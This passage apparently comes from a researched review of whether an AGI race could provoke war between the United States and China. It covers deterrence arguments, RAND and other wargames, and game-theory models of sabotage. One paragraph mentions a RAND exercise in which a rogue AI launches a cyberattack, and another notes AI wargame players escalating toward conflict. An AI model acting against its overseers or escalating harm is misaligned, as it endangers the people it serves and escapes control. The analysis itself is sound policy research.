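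Wildeford and Delaney outline a more confrontational option, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, hardens its projects, and hides their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Because it would keep an outright American victory possible, it could frighten China into attacking before the protections were ready.

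A state may attack despite poor odds if not attacking looks worse. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which chose a disastrous war because its leaders saw no acceptable future without one. Deterrence therefore also requires making peace tolerable for the side falling behind. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. But governments have little control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous changes.

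### What have games and exercises found?

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to test how people might respond to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support.

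The participants' advice depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever got it first favored more aggressive measures, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Many participants also wanted the government to get better at checking technical claims.

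These results support the idea that beliefs about AGI would affect the risk of war. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because the participants decided American policy without having to persuade a Chinese team. RAND's main findings also do not separate support for an attack from support for milder ways to counter China's progress. Another exercise in the series, Robot Insurgency, is less relevant because the main danger was a rogue AI, not a rival government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of that exercise, in which a simulated White House committee responded to a cyberattack by the AI.

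Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game in which players have used force, Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the front-runner from deploying a transformative AI.

MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret and kept developing AI, but more slowly. Even physical strikes did not halt AI development in the games its author had seen. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, but it suggests that the threat of sabotage might produce a long covert conflict instead of either peace or open war.

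Games like these cannot establish how likely an attack would be. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, warns that players bring their own biases and tend to act more readily than real governments do. Another passage in the magazine argues that a game played only once or twice is most useful for learning how and why players make decisions. By that standard, the reasoning in Two Moonshots is more informative than the number of participants who favored each policy.

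Games are easier to repeat with AI players than with people, but using AI players adds another uncertainty. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, so repeating the game many times might only measure one model's habits.

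Mathematical models avoid the biases of players, but their results depend on the payoffs the modeler assumes. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. For example, each country might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by sabotaging, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

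Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is true even of repeated rounds, which can make cooperation easier in other games because players can punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible in the last version, where continued competition adds to dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.
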